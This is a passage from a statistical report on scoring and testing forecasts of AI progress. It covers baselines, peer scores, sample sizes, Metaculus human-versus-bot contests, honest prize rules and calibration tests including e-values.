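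Nobody knew the 30% in advance, so this baseline has an unfair advantage over the forecasters it is compared with. It also changes if someone rewords half the questions from "will it happen?" to "will it fail to happen?", even though the forecasts still mean the same thing. For tournaments with mixed topics, Merkle and Hartman average the results over many random orderings of the answers. For AI milestones, it is easier to word every question so that "yes" means faster progress. The scorer can then see whether a miscalibrated forecaster leaned towards fast or slow progress.

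Numeric questions allow more demanding baselines. The simplest assumes that the record on the scoring date will be the same as today's. In the spring 2026 survey about METR's tests, that would have meant forecasting a year-end record of tasks about an hour and a half long, but METR published a result of twice that length before the survey closed. On a benchmark where the record is rising quickly, beating this baseline shows only that the forecaster expected progress.

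Trend extrapolation is harder to beat than a forecast of no change. If task length had been doubling every six months, for instance, extending the trend would have given about four hours for the end of 2026, close to the median expert's 3.4. A forecaster who beats no change but loses to trend extrapolation has added nothing a reader couldn't get by extending the trend. For test scores, which cannot go above 100%, the scorer should assume that the odds, rather than the percentage, keep growing at the same rate. A model that went from 50% to 75% in a year tripled its odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. Another tripling gives 9:1, or 90%, whereas a straight line through the percentages would already have reached 100%.

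A trend line fitted to the last year may give a very different forecast from one fitted to the last five, so the scorer also has to fix the period before the outcomes are known. A baseline also needs a spread, or it will get a terrible log score for a near miss. One way to choose the spread is to apply the same rule to earlier dates and see how far off it was.

### Difficulty adjustment and peer scores

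Baselines help with interpreting one forecaster's record, but comparing people who answered different questions also requires adjusting for difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews several methods. One takes the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the crowd consensus's score on the same question. Another standardises the forecaster's score by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. Item-response models, borrowed from educational testing, estimate each forecaster's skill together with how hard each question was and how well it separates good forecasters from bad.

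Witkowski and colleagues point out that forecasters still do best by reporting honestly after the scorer adds or subtracts anything that depends only on other people's reports and the outcome. Dividing can reward dishonest reports, because the divisor can depend on the outcome. Suppose a large crowd's forecasts cluster around 10%. If the event happens, the crowd's Brier scores are about nine times as spread out as they are if it does not, so standardising divides a forecaster's score by about nine times as much. By the weighting formula in the last section, someone who believes 10% then does best by reporting 1.2%. Standardised scores are fine for analysing forecasts that people made under another rule, but a scorer shouldn't tell forecasters in advance that they will be judged on them.

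Adjustment also needs a link between the question sets, usually people who answered both. ForecastBench, the running comparison from the last section, uses difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to compare current AI systems with superforecasters who answered a different set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports an objection that each layer of statistical adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is correct. When human and AI scores are close, the error in the adjustment can be larger than the difference between them.

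Peer scores avoid the bridge by comparing people question by question. Metaculus takes a forecaster's log score, subtracts the average log score of the other participants, and multiplies by 100. The scores of all participants sum to zero, and a positive score means better than the field. For two participants, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which on a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

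On the four tournament results, the superforecasters' average peer score against the experts would be −104, meaning the experts gave what happened nearly three times as much probability, on average, as the superforecasters did. A peer score depends on who else is forecasting. An average of 15 is very good against the usual users of Metaculus, but the same forecaster would score lower against stronger opponents. If everyone in the field expected slow progress, a forecaster could get an excellent peer score even though a simple trend line would have beaten them all.

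### How many questions it takes

Let *d* be the true average difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question, and *s* the standard deviation of that difference from one question to the next. Over *n* independent questions, the observed average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The usual test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 *s*/√*n* gives

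*n* = (2.80 *s*/*d*)²

Now take events that each have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster says 50% every time and another says 60%. When an event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09, and when it does not, worse by 0.11. The average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so telling them apart takes

*n* = (2.80 × 0.10/0.01)² = 784 questions

If the second forecaster says 10%, the average difference rises to 0.16 and the standard deviation to 0.40, and 49 questions are enough. In general, when one forecaster knows the true probability *p* and the other always says *q*, the number of questions needed is 7.84 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*)², so halving the second forecaster's error quadruples the number.

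Those examples make comparison look easier than it is in real contests, where both forecasters are wrong. In Aldous's simulations, true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%, and each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. A contestant with errors of 10 percentage points beat one with errors of 15 points in 78% of 100-question contests. But the formula gives roughly 1,100 questions as the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

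Nikos Bosse ran a similar simulation for Metaculus, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. He compared a perfect forecaster with others whose log odds contained random noise, scored them by the log rule, and repeated the contest 1,000 times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of contests, and a forecaster with half as much noise did so in about 24%. The less noisy forecaster's probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by the same formula it would take about 750 questions to reliably detect the difference between that forecaster and the perfect one.

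The 2022 tournament is much smaller than any of these. Even if the domain experts' four probabilities had been exactly right, it would take about 250 independent questions like those four to separate them from the superforecasters. Yet an ordinary paired test on the four Brier differences would give a p-value of about 0.015, which a scorer might treat as conclusive. The test estimates the noise from how much the differences vary, and they vary little here because all four questions resolved yes and the experts won each time by similar amounts. It doesn't account for the large swing that a "no" would have caused. With so few questions, the scorer should calculate the noise from the probabilities themselves, as in the estimate of 250 questions.

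All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent and the scorer runs a single test, at a time chosen in advance. The numbers are higher when the questions' outcomes share causes. A scorer who checks after every resolution and stops at the first significant result needs a different kind of test.

### The Metaculus contests between professionals and bots

Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots on the same questions, which cover politics, economics, technology and other subjects. It combines each team's forecasts into one. Metaculus chose the spring 2026 bot team by results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so any luck in those results did not carry over to the comparison.

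In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 head-to-head points over 93 questions, with a 95% interval from −28.63 to −11.41. Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00001. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the following season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The spring p-value would be about 0.49 if it were two-sided like the summer one.

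A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means about 1% less, such as 49.4% instead of 50%. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take around 1,650 questions. With 99 questions, the contest could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. Its result rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but the bots could still be slightly behind, level or slightly ahead. The evidence for the improvement from 2025 to 2026 is much stronger than the evidence about which team is better, since the change of 19 points is about four times its standard error.

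The spring contest also shows that counting wins can be misleading. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average scores were almost level. In a test that counted only wins, the professionals' lead would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. Counting wins is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability is 80%, someone who always says 90% will beat someone who says 80% on four questions out of five, but will have a worse average score in the long run.

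Individual rankings vary more than team averages. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring 2026, but only four did in the summer. Wilson found no significant change in the gap between the teams over the same period.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Proper scores reward honesty when a forecaster wants the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants first place can gain by misreporting. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two people forecast a single event, and whoever scores better wins a prize. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

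*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an even harsher example. Three contestants forecast 50%, 90% and 10% for an event whose true probability is 50%. The contestant who correctly says 50% cannot win, because one of the others will always be closer to the outcome.

The same thing happens with more questions, though less severely. Take *n* events, each with a true probability of 50%. Shifting every forecast by an amount *e*, up or down, raises the expected total Brier score by *ne*², but it also gives the total a standard deviation of *e*√*n*. A contestant whose luck turns out to be *z* standard deviations better than average therefore improves the total by

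*ze*√*n* − *ne*²

This is largest when *e* = *z*/(2√*n*). Winning a field of several hundred takes luck of about three standard deviations. With 25 questions, the best shift for a contestant hoping for that luck is 30 percentage points. It falls to 15 points with 100 questions and to less than five with 1,000. Contests on AI milestones often have a few dozen questions, so contestants have a strong incentive to shift their forecasts.

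A less accurate forecaster can win a contest even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 honest contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be about the 100th most accurate, and the best contestants never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' probabilities varied more, and some of them scored better because their errors happened to be in the direction of the outcomes.

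Aldous's result depends on how good the best contestants are. When he raised everyone's errors by 15 points, better forecasters did win more often, though less reliably than one might expect. He also notes that his model treats errors as independent, but real contestants read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. Repeated success is much stronger evidence of skill than one first place in one contest, because it is harder to explain by luck. The Good Judgment Project selected the top 2% of its forecasters each year as superforecasters, and they stayed accurate on new questions for at least two more years.

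Forecasters sometimes exaggerate deliberately too. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict college basketball results. The contest had the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

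### Prize rules that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a winner without chance can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a contestant can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do just as well. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* contestants, each wins with probability

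1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Since a contestant cannot affect the others' scores, the best way to raise the chance of winning is to raise the expected score, which means being honest. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first contestant thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

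When there are several questions, the organiser averages these chances over all of them and draws one winner. This works however strongly the questions depend on each other, so it suits AI milestones. But skill hardly affects who wins, because nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*. In a field of 100, a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win 2% of the time.

Another version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but honesty is guaranteed only if contestants regard the questions as independent. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of contestants, so going from 100 contestants to 1,000 multiplies it by 15. They propose a rule that makes each contestant's chance of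 winning rise smoothly with their total score, rather than jump when they take the lead. It is only approximately honest. Contestants may gain by shading their reports slightly, but whatever the others do, they always have a better option than a report further than a small set distance from their belief. In return, the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to log *n*, the same rate as if everyone were honest anyway. This rule also assumes independent questions.

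The lottery rules need a score with a limited range, so they work with the Brier score but not the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy cannot always give the forecaster with the better expected log score a better chance of winning. An organiser who prefers the log score for its treatment of small probabilities must therefore give up either the strict guarantee that honesty is best or the single prize.

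Dividing the money instead of awarding a single prize may be the best option for a contest on AI milestones. The organiser can give each contestant a share equal to their chance of winning under the lottery formula. With $5,000 and 100 contestants, everyone gets between $0 and $100, and a contestant who cares about expected winnings has the same reason to be honest as in the lottery. The Metaculus Cup does something similar. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the human participants in the contest that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. Sharing in proportion to points does not reward honesty perfectly, because the total number of points depends on the outcomes, but the distortion is small when no single question changes the total much.

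Recognition is often a larger reward than money, so a public leaderboard, like the one for the 2025 survey on AI progress, gives forecasters a reason to want first place even without a prize. An organiser can reduce this incentive by announcing before the contest that they will not publish individual ranks, only broad groups of forecasters whose scores can't be reliably distinguished on the questions asked.

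## Testing calibration on a handful of outcomes

A forecaster can outscore every other forecaster and still be poorly calibrated, so scorers need to test calibration separately. Many of the usual tests are unreliable with only a few dozen resolved questions.

### Reliability diagrams and their bias

The standard tool is the reliability diagram. The scorer sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the average forecast there. A calibrated forecaster's points should lie close to the diagonal. The binned calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of questions.

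Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a binned calibration error above zero, because of luck. Suppose a bin holds four questions, all rightly forecast at 50%. Exactly two events happen only three times in eight. Otherwise the observed share is off by 25 or 50 percentage points, so the expected gap is

(1/2 × 0.25) + (1/8 × 0.50) = 0.19

With 100 questions in the bin, the expected gap is 0.04. For *n* questions with probability *p*, it is roughly 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving the gap takes four times as many questions.

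The bias is just as bad across a whole diagram. On 40 questions, four each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected binned calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.03 on 1,000 questions spread the same way. The miscalibration term of the Brier score is also biased. For this forecaster, its expected value on the 40 questions is 0.042, almost as high as the 0.046 of the poorly calibrated forecaster in the last section. A short record will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than a long one, even if the two forecasters are equally good.

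Using fewer, wider bins reduces the noise, but it can hide real errors. If events given 10% happen too often and events given 40% too rarely, the two errors may cancel in a bin that covers both. The results also depend on the exact bin boundaries. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 forecasts of whether it would rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins looked drastically different.

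### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose isotonic regression instead, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones. The scorer puts the forecasts in order and writes 1 or 0 under each for its outcome. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the scorer replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never fall. Here is an example with six forecasts:

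| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The event given 20% happened and the one given 30% did not, so the method averages them, and it does the same for 60% and 70%. All four end up at 50% and form one bin. The scorer makes no choices that could change the curve, but it still depends on luck. In this example, the curve implies that events given 10% never happen, based on one question.

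Consistency bands show how much of the curve could be due to luck. The scorer repeatedly simulates outcomes as if every forecast were exactly right and refits the curve each time. At each forecast value, the band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves. If the real curve lies well outside the band, luck is a poor explanation. In a bin of four questions at 50%, the chance of no events is 6.25%, and so is the chance of four, so the 90% band runs from 0 to 100% and nothing can fall outside it. With 100 questions, it runs from 42% to 58%. The band applies to each forecast value separately, so a curve covering many values can easily fall outside it somewhere by chance. The method also assumes that the outcomes are independent (or at least interchangeable), and Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that this may not hold in practice.

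### Exact tests

If a forecaster used the same probability several times, the scorer can calculate the role of luck directly. Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 10% chance each, and four of them happened. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, the probability of exactly *k* events is

C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from ten. Adding this up for four or more events gives a p-value of 0.013. This is the exact binomial test. It uses no large-sample approximation, so it is valid for any number of questions. But the scorer must choose the group of forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Someone who tests ten groups and reports the worst should multiply its p-value by ten, which here gives 0.13.

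The test is much better at detecting small probabilities that were too low than ones that were too high. Even if the forecasts of 10% are right, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten events happens. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if there were at least 29 such questions and none of the events happened.

Most forecasters use many different probabilities, and the exact test extends to these. The scorer starts with no questions, when the number of events is certainly zero, and adds the questions one at a time. After adding a question with probability *p*, the probability of *k* events in total is

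new P(*k*) = (1 − *p*) × old P(*k*) + *p* × old P(*k* − 1)

For five forecasts of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the expected number of events is 0.75. If three happen, the recursion gives a p-value of 0.021.

A test based on the total number of events can miss serious miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to ten events, of which four happened, and 90% to ten others, of which six happened. The total is ten, exactly as expected, but the forecaster was badly overconfident at both ends. Spiegelhalter's Z catches this by asking whether the Brier score is worse than the forecasts themselves implied. For a forecast *p*, the actual Brier score minus the *p*(1 − *p*) expected from a correct forecast simplifies to (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). Adding this up over all questions and dividing by its standard deviation gives

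Z = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √(Σ(1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*))

A large positive Z is a sign of overconfidence, and a large negative Z is a sign of underconfidence. Scorers usually convert Z to a p-value with the normal curve. In the example, Z is 4.5, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.000004. The true probability of at least eight surprises in 20, when each has a 10% chance, is 0.0004, about a hundred times higher. With small sets of forecasts, the scorer should simulate the outcomes instead of using the normal curve. Z also ignores forecasts of 50%, because they get the same Brier score whether the event happens or not.

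*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* used this test on forecasts of whether repeating an experiment would again give a significant result. On 73 psychology studies, Z ranged from 5.2 to 10.0, and the test rejected calibration for all four forecasting methods. On 18 economics studies, it rejected calibration for only two of five. One of the three methods it did not reject (p = 0.15) had a worse Brier score than forecasting the base rate for every study would have had.

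### Why the Hosmer–Lemeshow test needs more data

The most popular calibration test in medicine is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It usually sorts the forecasts into ten bins of equal size and adds up, over all the bins,

(observed − expected events)² / expected events + (observed − expected non-events)² / expected non-events

It then compares the total with a chi-square distribution. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, explains that this works only if every group has enough expected events and non-events. Otherwise such tests may reject too often or too rarely.

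In the set of 40 questions above, the lowest bin has four forecasts of 5%, so the expected number of events is 0.2. If two happen, that bin alone adds 17 to the total, close to the 18.3 at which the test rejects calibration. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected events in each bin, which takes 100 questions at 5%. Ten such bins would need about a thousand questions, far more than any published set of AI milestones contains.

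The result of a calibration test can depend on the choice of bins even when there is a lot of data. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, studied predictions of credit card defaults in a data set of 30,000 card holders in Taiwan. They tried 80 reasonable ways of choosing the bins, and the p-values for a single prediction method ranged from 0 to 0.91.

### Betting against the forecaster

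The tests so far are valid only if the scorer runs them once, at a time fixed in advance. E-values let the scorer check after every resolution. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested claim is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. The forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and the sceptic, before the outcome is known, chooses a different probability *q*. The bet multiplies the sceptic's money by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not. If the forecaster is right, the expected multiplier is

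*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1

so the sceptic can't expect to make money, whatever *q* is. The sceptic puts everything into the next bet, and the money at any point is the product of all the multipliers so far. This product is the e-value.

Take the ten forecasts of 10% again, with a sceptic who says 30% every time. Each event triples the money, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.78. Suppose the outcomes came in this order:

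| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened? | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Sceptic's money ($) | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 5.44 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 |

Ville's inequality lets the scorer check after every question. If the forecasts are right, the probability that the sceptic's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount is at most α. With a starting amount of $1, the threshold for a test at the 5% level is $20. A sceptic who plans to stop on reaching $20 still ends with at most $1 on average, because every bet is fair. If the sceptic reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above $1. In the table, the sceptic passes $20 on question 7, so the scorer can reject calibration then, and the later fall to $17.90 does not undo the rejection.

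A scorer who looked only at the end would not have rejected, since the final e-value of 17.9 is below 20. One divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, here 0.056, while the exact binomial test gave 0.013 on the same outcomes. The e-value test has less power because it lets the scorer look at any time. The sceptic would have finished with $22.50 by using *q* = 40% throughout, but choosing *q* after seeing that four of ten events happened would make the test invalid.

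The logarithm of the sceptic's money equals the sceptic's total log score minus the forecaster's. To reach $20, the sceptic must therefore beat the forecaster by ln 20, or 3.0, in total. If the sceptic knows the true probability, the average gain per question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the forecast. If the forecaster says 10% and the true probability is 40%, the sceptic needs about ten questions to gain 3.0 on average. If the true probability is 20%, the sceptic needs nearly 70.

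These bets are fair only under the sequential condition, which requires each forecast to be a probability given all outcomes known before the next question resolves. On the four results from the 2022 tournament, someone betting the domain experts' probabilities against the superforecasters' would have turned $1 into $65. That isn't a valid e-value, partly because the results determined the thresholds. The bets also break the sequential condition, because the superforecasters gave all four probabilities at the same stage of the tournament and would presumably have raised the other three after the first surprise. Forecasters can meet the condition by updating their remaining forecasts after each resolution. If they don't, the scorer has to combine the e-values in another way, which the next section covers.

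### How the betting tests have performed

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) uses the same idea to compare two forecasters. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%, the second has the better expected Brier score only when the true probability is above 20%. So a sceptic who doubts that the first forecaster is at least as good bets that the true probability is above 20%, the midpoint, instead of betting against either forecast.

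A simulation used an ordinary t-test at the 5% level to compare two equally good forecasters on 600 questions. When the scorer also checked after 150, 300 and 450 questions and could stop at the first significant result, the test wrongly found a difference 12% of the time. E-values kept the false-positive rate within its guaranteed limit however often the scorer checked, but they detected real differences less often than the t-test.

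Henzi and Ziegel then compared rain forecasts for four European airports, made one to five days ahead. The e-values and conventional tests mostly agreed. In one comparison the e-value passed ten after 9% of the data, which could have saved a scorer years of waiting, but the same comparison at Zurich took 85%. The tests disagreed about one pair of methods at Brussels, where the p-value was 0.07 and the e-value was above 100. The conventional test tests whether one method is at least as good on average, while the e-value tests the stronger claim that it is at least as good every day, so rejecting that claim shows only that the other method was sometimes better.

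A sceptic also has to decide what to bet on, and can learn this from earlier outcomes. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses this approach for forecasts that give a whole distribution. For each result, the scorer records the probability that the forecaster gave to a value at or below it. If results keep coming in higher than the forecaster expected, these probabilities cluster near 100% instead of spreading evenly, and the sceptic bets that the next result will be high too.

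In simulations with 360 results, these e-values had similar power to conventional tests if the scorer stopped as soon as the e-value crossed the threshold. They were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for an even spread, at detecting distributions that were too wide or too narrow, but worse at detecting ones that were consistently too high or too low. However, the sceptic placed no bets on the first ten results, and many AI forecasters have fewer than ten resolved distributions.

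Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations. At Schwerin, the e-value for the wind forecasts was above ten million at the end of 2011 but close to zero at the end of the full period, over which the forecasts looked well calibrated. The forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the full record. The e-value fell because the sceptic was still betting on the old bias. The same could happen with someone forecasting AI progress who expected too little for two years, then overcorrected and expected too much for the next two.

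### Forecasts made several periods ahead

If someone forecasts a benchmark's level every month, three months ahead, multiplying the monthly e-values is invalid. The March forecast for June is made before the April and May results arrive, so a bet that was fair in March may no longer be fair by the end of May.

The solution is to divide the forecasts into three sequences. One contains the forecasts made in January, April, July and October, and the other two start in February and March. Within each sequence, the previous result is known by the time the next forecast is made, so the scorer can multiply the e-values as before. The average of the three products is a valid e-value on a date fixed in advance.

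Checking every month requires a correction, because Ville's inequality applies to each sequence separately and does not carry over to their average. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use one that Arnold and colleagues had derived. For forecasts made *h* periods ahead, the scorer takes the highest value that each of the *h* sequences has reached so far, averages these, and divides by *e* × ln *h*, where *e* is 2.718. The result must still reach 20 to reject at the 5% level, so the average before division has to be much higher:

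| Periods ahead | Divisor | Average needed to reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 60 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 97 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 135 |

Henzi and Ziegel use a different correction, which rejects only if the evidence would stay above 20 however the open bets turn out. It can be very conservative, because a single open bet that might lose nearly everything can prevent a rejection.

Grob and colleagues tested models that forecast inflation one, three, six and 12 months ahead in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. For the euro area, one model's one-month forecasts passed a conventional test on the full record with a p-value of 0.815. The e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about ten million, because the model had been too confident during the inflation surge. Three related models were also overconfident in the United States during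 the 2008–09 financial crisis, and their e-values rose sharply at every horizon.

At longer horizons the method lost power, because each sequence was shorter and the threshold higher. It still detected very large errors but often missed smaller ones. The US test covered 470 months, whereas someone who forecasts a benchmark every quarter, one year ahead, would have only 20 forecasts after five years, split into four sequences of five. A sceptic who waits for ten results in each sequence before betting would not have started betting by then.

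### What passing a test means

A clinical paper, *Development and Validation of Daping Orthopedics Operative Risk Scoring System*, treats a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value above 0.05 as "suggesting good model fit". That reading is risky unless the test had a good chance of detecting poor fit. For ten forecasts of 10%, the exact binomial test rejects at the 5% level if four or more events happen. The chance of that depends on how wrong the forecasts are:

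| True probability of each event | Chance that the test rejects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 40% | 62% |

If the events are twice as likely as the forecaster said, the forecaster still passes the test 88% of the time. A calibrated forecaster passes 98.7% of the time, only 1.12 times as often, so a pass is weak evidence of calibration. Detecting the doubled risk with 80% power takes roughly 80 questions.

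E-values can be even less informative when they fail to reject, because the sceptic may have bet badly. Henzi and colleagues built a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in which the sceptic estimates the miscalibration from half the data and bets on the other half. Ebrahim tried it on simulated samples of 1,000 observations from a slightly wrong model, and the vast majority of the e-values were between 0 and 1, so taking a value below 1 as support for the model would have been a mistake in nearly every sample.

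A confidence interval shows how uncertain a calibration estimate is. If one of ten events forecast at 10% happens, the observed frequency matches the forecasts exactly, but the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 0.3% to 45%. Readers learn much more from that interval, reported with the smallest error the test had a good chance of detecting, than from "no significant miscalibration".

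## When outcomes move together

Forecasts of AI milestones often violate both of the conditions that the tests in the last section rely on. The exact binomial test requires independent outcomes, meaning that learning how some questions resolved would not change the right probabilities for the others. The sceptic's bets require only the weaker sequential condition, that each forecast takes account of the outcomes so far.

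### Independence and the sequential condition

Forecasters can meet the sequential condition on strongly dependent questions if they keep updating. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, compare this condition to a series of laboratories, each ensuring that its result is valid given the results before it. Suppose a forecaster gives a coding milestone and a mathematics milestone 10% each, then raises the mathematics milestone to 40% when the coding milestone happens. If 40% is right, a bet at the new odds is fair, even though the outcomes are strongly dependent.

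Forecasts issued on a single day about a single technology can fail both assumptions. Suppose the next two years of AI progress have a 20% chance of being fast and an 80% chance of being slow. Each of ten milestones has a 42% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. The overall probability for each is

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 10%

so a forecaster who knows all this correctly writes 10% beside every question. When the first milestone happens, the chance that progress is fast jumps from 20% to 84%, and the right probability for the next milestone becomes 36%. A sceptic who can still bet against the old 10%, by saying 30% as before, now makes an average profit of 57 cents on the dollar from a forecaster who made no mistake. The binomial test goes wrong too. Four or more of the ten milestones happen 13% of the time, ten times as often as the test assumes.

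The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were in this position. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so none of them could revise the Olympiad forecast after the records on MATH and MMLU rose in 2023. Dividing the forecasts into separate sequences, as Henzi and Ziegel do for forecasts made several periods ahead, doesn't solve the problem with the bets. If every forecast dates from the same day, each sequence contains only one forecast, so it has no successive bets to multiply together.

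### The effective number of questions

Over *n* independent questions, the average difference between two forecasters' scores has variance *s*²/*n*, where *s* is again the standard deviation of the difference on one question. If pairs of differences have an average correlation of *r*, the variance becomes

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

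*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the tournament's 38 resolved questions count as 38/8.4, or about 4.5.

| Questions | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 38 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 172 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The effective number of questions stays below 1/*r*, however many a scorer adds. By the earlier estimate, separating the domain experts from the superforecasters would take about 250 independent questions like the four in the table. If *r* is 0.2, the effective number can't reach even 5. Reaching 250 requires an average correlation below 0.004, which in practice means collecting questions over many years and many subjects.

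The formula uses the correlation between score differences, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. On a yes/no question, the difference between two fixed forecasts' scores has one value for "yes" and another for "no". If the same forecaster gave the higher probability on two questions, the score differences are exactly as correlated as the outcomes. If each forecaster gave the higher probability on one question, the correlation changes sign, and the effects of a shared surprise on the score differences tend to cancel. Two forecasters who each expect faster progress on half the questions are therefore easier to compare than two who disagree in the same direction throughout. In the table of four results, the experts gave the higher probability every time, which makes the comparison harder.

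Shared shocks can still affect the difference between two forecasters' scores when both answer the same questions, even though the questions' difficulty cancels out. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) found this in economic forecasts by the OECD and the IMF, where common factors strongly affected the score differences across countries.

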